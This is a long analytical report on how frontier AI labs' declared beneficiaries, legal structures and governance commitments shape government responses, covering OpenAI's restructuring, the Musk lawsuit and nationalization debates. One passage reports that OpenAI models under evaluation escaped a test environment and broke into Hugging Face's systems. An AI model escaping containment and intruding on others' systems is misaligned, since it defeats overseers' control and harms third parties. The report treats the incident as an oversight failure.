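# How the declared beneficiaries of a frontier AI project shape state responses and coalitions

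## Who a project says it is for, and what governments can do about it

A frontier AI project is a private or public effort to build artificial intelligence at or beyond the current limit of capability. The best known belong to American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. Each project's developer also says whom the work is for. It may name all of humanity, its own country, or the citizens of a state that does not want to depend on foreign AI. The group it names is the project's declared beneficiary.

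Whether a project's choice of declared beneficiaries changes what governments do is an open question. A promise to serve humanity might reassure foreign governments, but it might also persuade the home government that the project is too important to leave to a private firm. A promise to serve the nation might win subsidies at home and provoke a rival abroad.

### Beneficiary, controller, funder and host

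People in this debate often confuse four questions: whom a project claims to benefit, who makes its decisions, who pays for it, and which state (the "host state") can apply its law and force to the project's staff, computers and models. The answers are all different for OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit under Delaware law. Its mission, on which its Charter elaborates, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, that nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the operating company, appoints all its directors and can replace them at any time. The operating company is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. But Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nothing suggested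 that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). When the current structure took effect in October 2025, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI committed to having only one more Foundation director off the company's board within a year.

OpenAI's declared beneficiary is humanity, but its money comes from corporate and state-backed investors. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. In March 2026 the company raised another $122 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that most of it came from Amazon ($50 billion), Nvidia ($30 billion) and SoftBank ($30 billion). Of Amazon's share, $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.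 OpenAI (2026) also listed as investors MGX, which is backed by Abu Dhabi, and Temasek, which belongs to the government of Singapore, so foreign states have a financial interest in a project over which they have no jurisdiction. Humanity owns no shares, and its nearest proxy is the Foundation, whose interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly 0.025% of that sum, though the restructuring had taken place only two months before the year ended.

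OpenAI's host is the United States and, within it, California and Delaware in particular. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI keeps its headquarters in California, must give 21 days' notice before moving them, and accepts the jurisdiction of a San Francisco court over disputes. The memorandum also commits OpenAI to its mission of benefiting all of humanity and describes its charitable assets in California as benefiting "the People of California". In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", so Attorney General Kathy Jennings, whom Delaware voters elected, legally represents people worldwide.

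OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The company dropped that plan after Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, intervened, and Jennings attached conditions to its replacement. Under those conditions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model.

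This is about as clear a case as exists of a declared beneficiary changing what a government could do. The declaration had legal force because OpenAI had written it into the purposes of a charity, and charity law gave two attorneys general a duty to enforce those purposes. If an ordinary company had put the same sentence on its website, Jennings would have had no beneficiaries to represent.

### Three framings

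A universal-benefit framing names all of humanity as the beneficiary. It suggests to foreigners that they will share in the gains, and to employees and the public that profit comes second. Its weakness is that humanity has no government, court or treasury, so somebody else must act for it, usually an official of the host state. Appeals on behalf of so wide a group also have a poor record. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) examines attempts to have nuclear weapons and climate change treated as threats to humanity as a whole, and concludes that none had yet succeeded. These cases concern shared dangers, so the finding may not apply to shared benefits.

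A national champion is a private firm that a government favours and expects to serve national goals. Governments have long treated steelmakers, shipbuilders and telecommunications firms this way, with subsidies and tailored policies. A firm cannot give itself this status, but it can seek it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how the leading companies invoked national security when the US government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025. OpenAI urged a plan that would "strengthen American national security". It has spoken of humanity in its mission, of the nation to federal officials, and of jobs and tax revenue for its "home state" in the agreement with California. These statements are compatible, but they show that a project's declared beneficiary can depend on the audience.

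Sovereign AI is a state's effort to have AI that foreign firms or governments cannot switch off or control. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) divides it into control over data, computing power, models and the rules that govern them, and stresses that states have each of these to varying degrees. *Sovereign AI* (2025) likewise treats it as managing dependence on others, with complete self-sufficiency at one end of a scale. Political control over content matters as well as supply. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Koreans began work on their own language models after OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, contrary to Seoul's position.

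Companies use the sovereignty framing too. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, presents reliance on foreign technology as a danger to Europe's "citizens, businesses, and governments". Yew and colleagues point out that foreign suppliers now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models to governments, and warn that private vendors may define sovereignty on their own terms. A state can buy such a product and remain dependent on the seller. Mistral could be both a sovereign AI supplier and a national champion, but the two framings differ in emphasis. A government backs a national champion mainly to win markets, whereas it seeks sovereignty mainly to avoid depending on other countries' companies.

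### What a host state can do

Host states' responses can be roughly ranked by how much of the decision-making the government takes over. The mildest is endorsement, such as President Trump's backing for Stargate, a $500 billion programme of AI infrastructure. Subsidy comes next. India pays for computing power for domestic developers, and *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) notes that the government may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. Regulation imposes duties without payment. For example, a 2023 order by President Biden required developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results.

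A government can become a part-owner of an AI company by taking equity. The US government already has a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government...* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated giving US public funds 5% of each leading AI company. A government can intervene more directly in a company's operations through compulsion. In mid-2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had judged ready for release. The most extreme option is seizure, which the US has not used, although a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*.

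Nationalization is the transfer of a firm or its assets to state ownership. Soft nationalization is growing state control over private laboratories through law, contracts, equity or oversight, without full ownership. The idea rests on a point made in the online discussion of the essay *Soft Nationalization*, that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it and that the US government probably wants only certain kinds of control. The Cairo Review expects Washington to escalate in stages. It would first demand information about models, then require permission for some training and deployment, and then draw laboratories into classified work. Outright nationalization would follow only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. On this view, soft nationalization has begun in the United States, but formal nationalization is not close.

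Kalash says that nationalization itself has begun, but counts subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts as forms of it. The two accounts disagree more about what counts as nationalization than about what has happened, and the narrower definition is more useful here. If a subsidy is already nationalization, the word no longer distinguishes funding a laboratory from running it, and a laboratory's declared beneficiary might well encourage a government to do one and not the other.

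Political scientists use "state capture" to mean private interests gaining control of a government. A reader new to the subject could easily take it to mean a government gaining control of a company's decisions, for which "capture by the state" is the safer term. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes the related problem of regulatory capture, in which talk of an AGI race lets companies shape policy to entrench themselves. One transaction can allow influence in both directions. A 5% public stake in an AI company gives the government a claim on the company but also a reason to go easy on it, and Kalash warns that firms might treat the stake as "political insurance".

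### What foreign states can do

A foreign government cannot send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco or order its staff to stop work. It has five broad options.

A government can respond to a frontier AI project by joining it, buying access to models or computing power from the leading companies, or building a rival. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together, and argues that such a project would be more legitimate and less adversarial than one run by a single company or state. Yet the key incentive in that proposal is access to advanced chips, which would attract members whatever the partnership declared about its purpose. Belfield estimates that the data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 could draw five gigawatts, about as much as the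 largest nuclear power plants produce, and require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Few states could pay for a rival on that scale, however excluded they felt.

Restricting a project is one of a state's easier options. South Korea's data protection authority, for example, investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for sending users' data abroad without the required safeguards. A state can also sabotage a project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a scenario in which countries hold back one another's AI programmes by threatening to damage them. This balance would be hard to keep because security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for rival states to watch progress and interfere with it.

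### The problem of inference

A finding that frontier projects promising to serve humanity attract the most state control would be weak evidence that the promise itself causes the control, because projects with different declared beneficiaries also differ in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic both name humanity, but they also build some of the most capable models, operate under US jurisdiction and make products that armed forces want. Mistral names Europe, but it is also technically weaker and operates under French law. Any of these differences could change how a government responds.

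The most obvious alternative to framing as an explanation for state responses is capability. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards deeper control: a model crossing a dangerous threshold, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the technology, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. None of these concerns whom a laboratory says it serves. Other explanations are not specific to AI. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control. The Council on Foreign Relations treats the Trump administration's interventions in companies as a single evolving pattern. Washington's shareholdings now include Intel, which runs no AGI project.

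Governments can also influence who a project says it is for. The companies that wrote to Washington about national security in 2025 were responding to a government that had asked for their views and already saw AI as a contest with China. Official attitudes may have shaped the companies' declarations more than the reverse.

There are still reasons to think that declarations matter. Securitization theory, from the Copenhagen School of international relations, holds that an issue becomes a security matter when influential speakers present it as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) emphasises the theory's other condition, that legislatures, publics or other relevant audiences must accept the claim. According to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), the United States, the European Union and China all treat AI as a security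 matter but turn that concern into policy through different institutions. Because institutions determine what acceptance leads to, the same declaration could matter a good deal in Washington and hardly at all in Brussels.

Better evidence would come from comparisons that hold one factor constant. Comparing two equally capable laboratories in the same host state, but with different declared beneficiaries, would show what the framing adds. Real pairs rarely match so closely, but OpenAI and Anthropic allow an imperfect comparison. They share a host state, and both name humanity as the beneficiary. In early 2026 the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic, which refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while OpenAI's government work was expanding. Both companies declared the same beneficiary, so that cannot explain why the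 government treated them differently. A likelier cause is the terms on which each company would work with the military.

Two laboratories that promise to benefit humanity can face different regulation because they are in different countries. A laboratory in Hangzhou that made this promise would still have to register its models, and would answer to a party-state that can steer it through data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power. In the United States, a laboratory with the same promise faces a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to its most advanced models 30 days before release, under an executive order of June 2026.

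OpenAI has kept the same mission since 2015, but federal reporting requirements arrived in 2023 and the pre-release scheme in 2026. The mission therefore cannot explain why the federal government acted when it did, though it may have influenced the form its action took.

Framing can probably influence foreign governments more, because they cannot inspect a laboratory and have to guess at its intentions. The Cairo Review criticises Anthropic for combining the case for safety with the case for an American lead over China, arguing that this gives Beijing reason to see US laboratories as parts of a national-security project. The argument is reasonable, but Beijing could reach the same conclusion from American controls on chip exports, which would remain in place whatever Anthropic wrote.

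## What the laboratories' founding documents promise, and to whom

### OpenAI before the Charter

When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation on 11 December 2015, they named humanity as its beneficiary. Its goal was to advance AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make money (OpenAI 2015). The founders wanted to build "value for everyone rather than shareholders", and they promised to share any patents with the world and encourage researchers to publish. They didn't mention any country or government. They gave up little by making this promise at the time, because OpenAI had no shareholders or product, and donors including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services had pledged $1 billion.

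One sentence of the announcement has since changed. On OpenAI's website, the founders now call for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original ended "as is possible safely", as quoted in both *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The founders had therefore promised wide distribution only as far as safety allowed. It is unclear when or why "safely" disappeared. Its removal did not signal a more open policy, because by 2018 OpenAI was already warning that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

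The nonprofit's tax returns give a better record of how the mission changed. Most American charities must describe their mission each year in a filing to the Internal Revenue Service, which can use the description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the wording for every year from 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly. It dropped the sentence about openness in 2018. In 2021 it changed its mission from helping the world build AI to building general-purpose AI itself. It added "safely" in 2022, then in 2024 cut the statement to one sentence, which says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

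OpenAI's stated beneficiary hardly changed, going from "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" to "all of humanity". The larger revisions changed who would do the work and under what restraints. The 2024 version omits both "safely" and the older phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, sees the deletions as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety, and argues that it is hard to hold boards to a duty their mission does not mention. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) gives OpenAI's explanation that its words and approach "changed to serve the same goal". Ebrahim's case on safety is weaker than it looks, because only the returns for 2022 and 2023 described an AI that "safely benefits humanity", and OpenAI had been using the one-sentence mission elsewhere since 2018.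 The Delaware Department of Justice also describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. The deletion about money is more telling, because the claim to be free of financial constraint was no longer true when OpenAI filed the 2024 return in late 2025. By then, investors had put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured.

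### The Charter of 2018

OpenAI's Charter contains its fullest promise to humanity. It commits OpenAI to using any influence it gains over AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI would count its mission as fulfilled even if someone else built AGI with its help. The Charter's best-known sentence is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests before their own, and that person can normally sue if the fiduciary fails to do so. Humanity cannot sue, so OpenAI used the language of a legal duty without saying who could enforce it.

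In its most unusual clause, the Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It does not define "value-aligned", so OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified.

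This promise is striking for governments because it has no national limit. A laboratory in Paris or Beijing could qualify on the same terms as one in California. A company that saw itself as an American champion could hardly have made such an offer, and Washington would probably have blocked OpenAI from helping a Chinese laboratory, since the US restricts exports of advanced technology to China. The Charter does not mention governments. OpenAI promised instead to cooperate with "other research and policy institutions" and to help create a global community.

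OpenAI's leaders had nevertheless been thinking about governments while they refined that strategy. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of OpenAI in The New Yorker, drawing on interviews and documents from the time. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* summarises an episode from 2017, when an ethics adviser suggested an international body to cooperate on AI safety. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, suggested playing powers such as China and Russia against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Staff came to call this the "countries plan". PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* reports that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which refusing to fund OpenAI would become "kind of dangerous" for any nation.

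OpenAI denies that anyone took such a plan seriously and says people only discussed ways to encourage cooperation between nations. Clark works for a competitor, which is a reason for some caution, though the reporters also had documents. Nothing suggests that OpenAI ever carried out the plan. Still, the episode shows that a project that promises to benefit all of humanity and belongs to no nation can adopt very different policies towards states, such as inviting them all to cooperate or offering itself to the highest bidder.

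### What changed in April 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission sentence word for word and sets out five principles beneath it: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits the fiduciary duty to humanity and the promise to stop competing and assist. The nearest replacement is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with "governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is weaker because it doesn't specify when it would apply or require OpenAI to give way to anyone.

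The new principles also give governments a much larger role. Altman wants democratic processes, not laboratories alone, to settle key decisions about AI, and suggests that governments may need new economic models to spread prosperity. OpenAI presented itself as humanity's fiduciary in 2018, but by 2026 it was asking public institutions to share that responsibility. A government that wanted to intervene could cite the company's own words as a reason, although Altman did not specify which government should act or how.

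OpenAI has not withdrawn its promise to step aside for a safer project. The clause was still intact in the Charter on OpenAI's website when the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) checked in September. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which may be right as a prediction. Altman had promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving the clause out of the new ones.

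OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware require it to keep the Charter. The California Attorney General requires the operating company to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it "will use to execute the Mission", and Delaware requires the company to use those principles. OpenAI therefore has two sets of principles in force, and only the older one, the Charter, has any legal backing.

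### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation in Delaware. Its corporate purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI names the same beneficiary, but Anthropic has never had a parent charity and uses a different mechanism to protect that commitment.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described publicly in 2023, is meant to protect the company's promise to humanity. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of share that lets them elect some of the company's directors, rising in stages to a majority of the board. In principle, people who gain nothing from Anthropic's profits can then outvote those who do. As a safeguard against the trustees, a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders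 can change the trust without their agreement. Anthropic's beneficiaries also have no attorney general to represent them, as OpenAI's do in Delaware.

DeepMind tried to protect its mission by contract. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, reportedly on condition that Google set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in the Economist's magazine 1843 that a further agreement would give that board control of any AGI DeepMind created. If so, Google would have given up the final say over a technology that it had paid for and that could be very valuable. Neither company published the agreement, and outsiders could not tell who sat on the board.

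DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking greater independence. The Wall Street Journal's Parmy Olson reported in 2021 that they had asked for a legal structure used by nonprofits, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google refused, and in 2023 it merged the laboratory with its Google Brain team to form Google DeepMind, which describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Google's published AI principles are the main public constraint on how the laboratory pursues that mission. Google wrote them, and in February 2025 it removed their pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. The military condition of 2014, if it was still in force, was part of a private agreement that no outsider could enforce.

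### Laboratories that promise less

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to "understand the universe", a purpose with no obvious beneficiary. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (May 2025) that xAI was a public benefit corporation without a charitable mission. Three months later, CNBC reported that xAI had given up its public benefit status in 2024. Musk was by then suing OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its promise to humanity.

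In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the shareholder votes, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. The beneficiary is each user, which suits a company that sells services to individuals. DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, describes its purpose as curiosity about AGI and names no beneficiary. The company's mission doesn't mention a national purpose, but Liang has told Chinese interviewers that China should contribute to basic innovation and stop relying on other countries' research.

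| Laboratory | Declared beneficiary | Who decides | What binds the laboratory to its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All of humanity | Company directors, whom the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Charity law, the company's charter and agreements with California and Delaware |
| Anthropic | Humanity, over the long term | Directors, a majority of whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect | Public benefit purpose and the trust, which a large majority of shareholders can change |
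| Google DeepMind | Humanity | Google and its parent, Alphabet | Google's AI principles, which Google can rewrite |
| xAI | None named | Elon Musk | No special duty |
| Meta | Every individual user | Mark Zuckerberg | No special duty |
| DeepSeek | None named | Liang Wenfeng | No special duty, though Chinese regulators can direct its work |

Three of the six laboratories name humanity as a beneficiary, but their promises differ greatly in legal force. OpenAI's is the most binding because the company began as a charity.

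### Who can enforce a promise to humanity

State attorneys general are the most powerful enforcers, but only where a charity exists. Two of them intervened in OpenAI's restructuring. Private citizens usually cannot act in their place. Musk applied to California for "relator" status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf, and the attorney general's office refused in April 2025. The same month, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned the office to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, but the coalition could not compel it to act.

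In their response to that petition, OpenAI's lawyers said the law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the public benefit, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the interests of shareholders. Delaware's statute lets shareholders sue over that balance if together they own at least 2% of the company, or $2 million worth of shares in a listed company if that is less. Directors owe no such duty to the public whom the company exists to benefit, so the right to complain that it has neglected humanity belongs to its investors, who may well have gained from the neglect.

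No foreign government can enforce any of these promises in its role as a government. It can apply its own competition or privacy law to a laboratory that does business on its territory, but it can't use those laws to hold the laboratory to its mission. At most, a state investment fund with a large enough stake, such as Abu Dhabi or Singapore might hold in OpenAI, could sue as a shareholder. Governments such as France's and India's therefore have to rely on officials in Delaware and California to enforce the promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity.

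OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is much more precise than its Charter's promise of benefits for all, which specifies no amount, date or claimant. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI was verified, whichever came first, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft could go to court if OpenAI broke those terms.

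### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, tried to enforce its mission as a donor. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached it by building a for-profit business. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the for-profit company dismantled. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, replied that he had attached no conditions to the money and so had no trust to enforce. She also told jurors that "not 1 but 2 state attorneys general" already oversaw the nonprofit, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

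Timing decided the case. Musk argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had created its for-profit arm in 2019. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, twice declined to end the case on this point before trial and left it to the jury.

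Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury in Oakland took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jurors found that he had known of the conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed. Their verdict was advisory, according to Swift and Miller's *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (2026), but the judge adopted it. Musk announced an appeal and called the outcome a technicality, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

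The jury that ruled against Musk never considered whether OpenAI had kept its promise, though the verdict is often taken as a vindication of the company. It also did not decide whether a donor's gift can turn a mission statement into an enforceable trust. Even if Musk had won, he would have established a right for donors, and almost nobody outside the United States gave OpenAI founding money.

### How the 2025 agreements are working

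The attorneys general have more tools than Musk had. Under the California agreement, OpenAI's nonprofit directors owe fiduciary duties to the mission and the "public beneficiaries", which gives the Charter's phrase some of the legal force it lacked in 2018. The operating company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets. It must publish a progress report at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly. The office can hire experts to review major transactions at the nonprofit's expense. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

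The nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of share, and the nonprofit's directors may decide to give that share up. The attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes of control. This allows time to object, but the agreement does not give the office a veto.

Not For Private Gain, a project run by lawyers at two advocacy organisations, reviewed 20 commitments in September 2026. It judged that OpenAI had met five and presumably met eight more. It classed three commitments, on safety decisions, resources for the nonprofit and the independence of directors, as potentially breached. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The group wrote "presumably" because OpenAI has published so little. For instance, the contract that gives the nonprofit's safety committee its power of approval is secret, so outsiders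 cannot tell how far that power extends. The group opposed the restructuring, although its *November update* had called the final deal a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

There is some evidence that the committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He reported no resistance from the company. But the committee consists of part-time directors, and the reviewers found no staff dedicated to helping them. OpenAI had not yet named the second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, a step due by late October. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". His testimony is hard to reconcile with an agreement that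 makes the nonprofit's committee responsible for overseeing safety.

A security failure in July 2026 strained the arrangement. OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. In June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. Safety is the one area where OpenAI's directors must disregard shareholders' returns altogether. The reviewers did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings, so they could not establish that it had failed. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

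The reviewers also asked OpenAI whether it still stands by the promise to stop and assist, and whether the safety committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Both questions concern whom the project serves, but the agreements do not clearly require OpenAI to answer either one.

### From "humanity" to "democratic AI"

The laboratories kept their universal missions, but in policy debates they began to tie their work to the leadership of the United States and other democracies. In July 2024 Altman argued in the Washington Post that the world faced a choice between a democratic vision of AI, led by the United States and its allies, and an authoritarian one. That October Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should secure a lead in powerful AI and then offer its benefits to a widening group of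 countries. In January 2025 OpenAI announced a partnership with US national laboratories under the title "Strengthening America's AI leadership". In February, when Google removed its weapons pledge, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika of Google wrote in the accompanying post that "democracies should lead in AI development". By May OpenAI was marketing "democratic AI" to foreign governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme.

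None of these statements withdrew the promise to humanity. Altman and Amodei both argued that people everywhere would be better off if democracies led. But they divided the world into states that should control the technology and states that should receive it later or on conditions. A Chinese official could read the 2018 Charter as an offer that included China, but could not easily read the 2024 statements that way.

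The US government had already made this division when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, nearly two years before Altman's article. The companies adopted it at a time when they wanted the government's help with energy, chips and regulation.

In these documents, "democratic" can also mean giving the public a say over AI. In 2023 OpenAI funded "democratic inputs" experiments in letting members of the public help set rules for AI systems. Altman returned to that sense in the principles of April 2026, where democratization means spreading power widely and settling important questions by democratic processes. A coalition of democracies that concentrated AI in a few allied capitals could satisfy the 2024 meaning but violate the 2026 one. Laboratories benefit from the ambiguity because the same word can reassure both officials in Washington who want an American lead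 and members of the public who fear powerful companies.

Two months later Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, moved further back towards the universal language of 2015. They promised to build AI "in service of humanity" and to give "everyone on Earth" a personal AGI. They warned against concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals, and did not single out authoritarian states. They called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects and slow development when necessary. This would give governments outside the United States a say that no charter or trust has offered them, but Altman and Pachocki did not specify which countries would belong or whether China would be included.

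## When a promise to share benefits changes what other governments do

When Altman and Pachocki promised AGI to "everyone on Earth", governments outside the United States had to judge whether the promised benefits were worth more than anything they could gain by building a rival system. They also had to judge whether OpenAI, and the US government that can give it orders, would keep the promise once the technology existed. Formal work on both problems began before OpenAI was founded.

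### Why everyone might deserve a share

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) asks what governments with very different values should all want if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, were coming. It concludes that everyone alive at the time should get some of the benefit. Its main argument is that if superintelligence might destroy humanity, its developers endanger people who have no part in the project, such as a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. Nobody could compensate her after a disaster, so fairness requires that she share in the gains if things go well.

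Bostrom and colleagues also argue from the size of the gains. Giving every person $40,000 a year would cost 5% of world output if the economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. A very rich state could then transform lives everywhere by giving away 0.1% of its income, and whether it gave anything at all would matter much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

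A third argument appeals to self-interest. Nobody knows for certain who will build superintelligence, and most people value their first million dollars more than their tenth. Everyone could therefore gain by agreeing in advance to share the wealth it creates, much as households gain from insurance. The same reasoning applies to power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

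These arguments are about what governments should want, and they give a government that wants to win only limited reasons to share. The fairness argument persuades only those who care about fairness. The insurance argument weakens as it becomes clearer who is ahead, because a confident leader needs insurance less, while a state that is behind wants it more but has less to offer in return. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and warns that states' incentives to sign an agreement may depend heavily on that gap.

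Abundance makes a promise to share benefits more credible, because the giver gives up little by keeping it. But this argument works best for things people can have enough of, such as food or medicine. States also compete for relative power, so a state that receives 0.1% of another's income may still fear what the other will do with the rest.

### How rivalry makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

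A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety, s, by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes its AI more dangerous, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en.

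With µ at 0.5, two teams at full enmity choose a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. Halving their enmity reduces that chance to 50%, and at an enmity of 0.25 both teams take every precaution. If five teams compete at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 90%.

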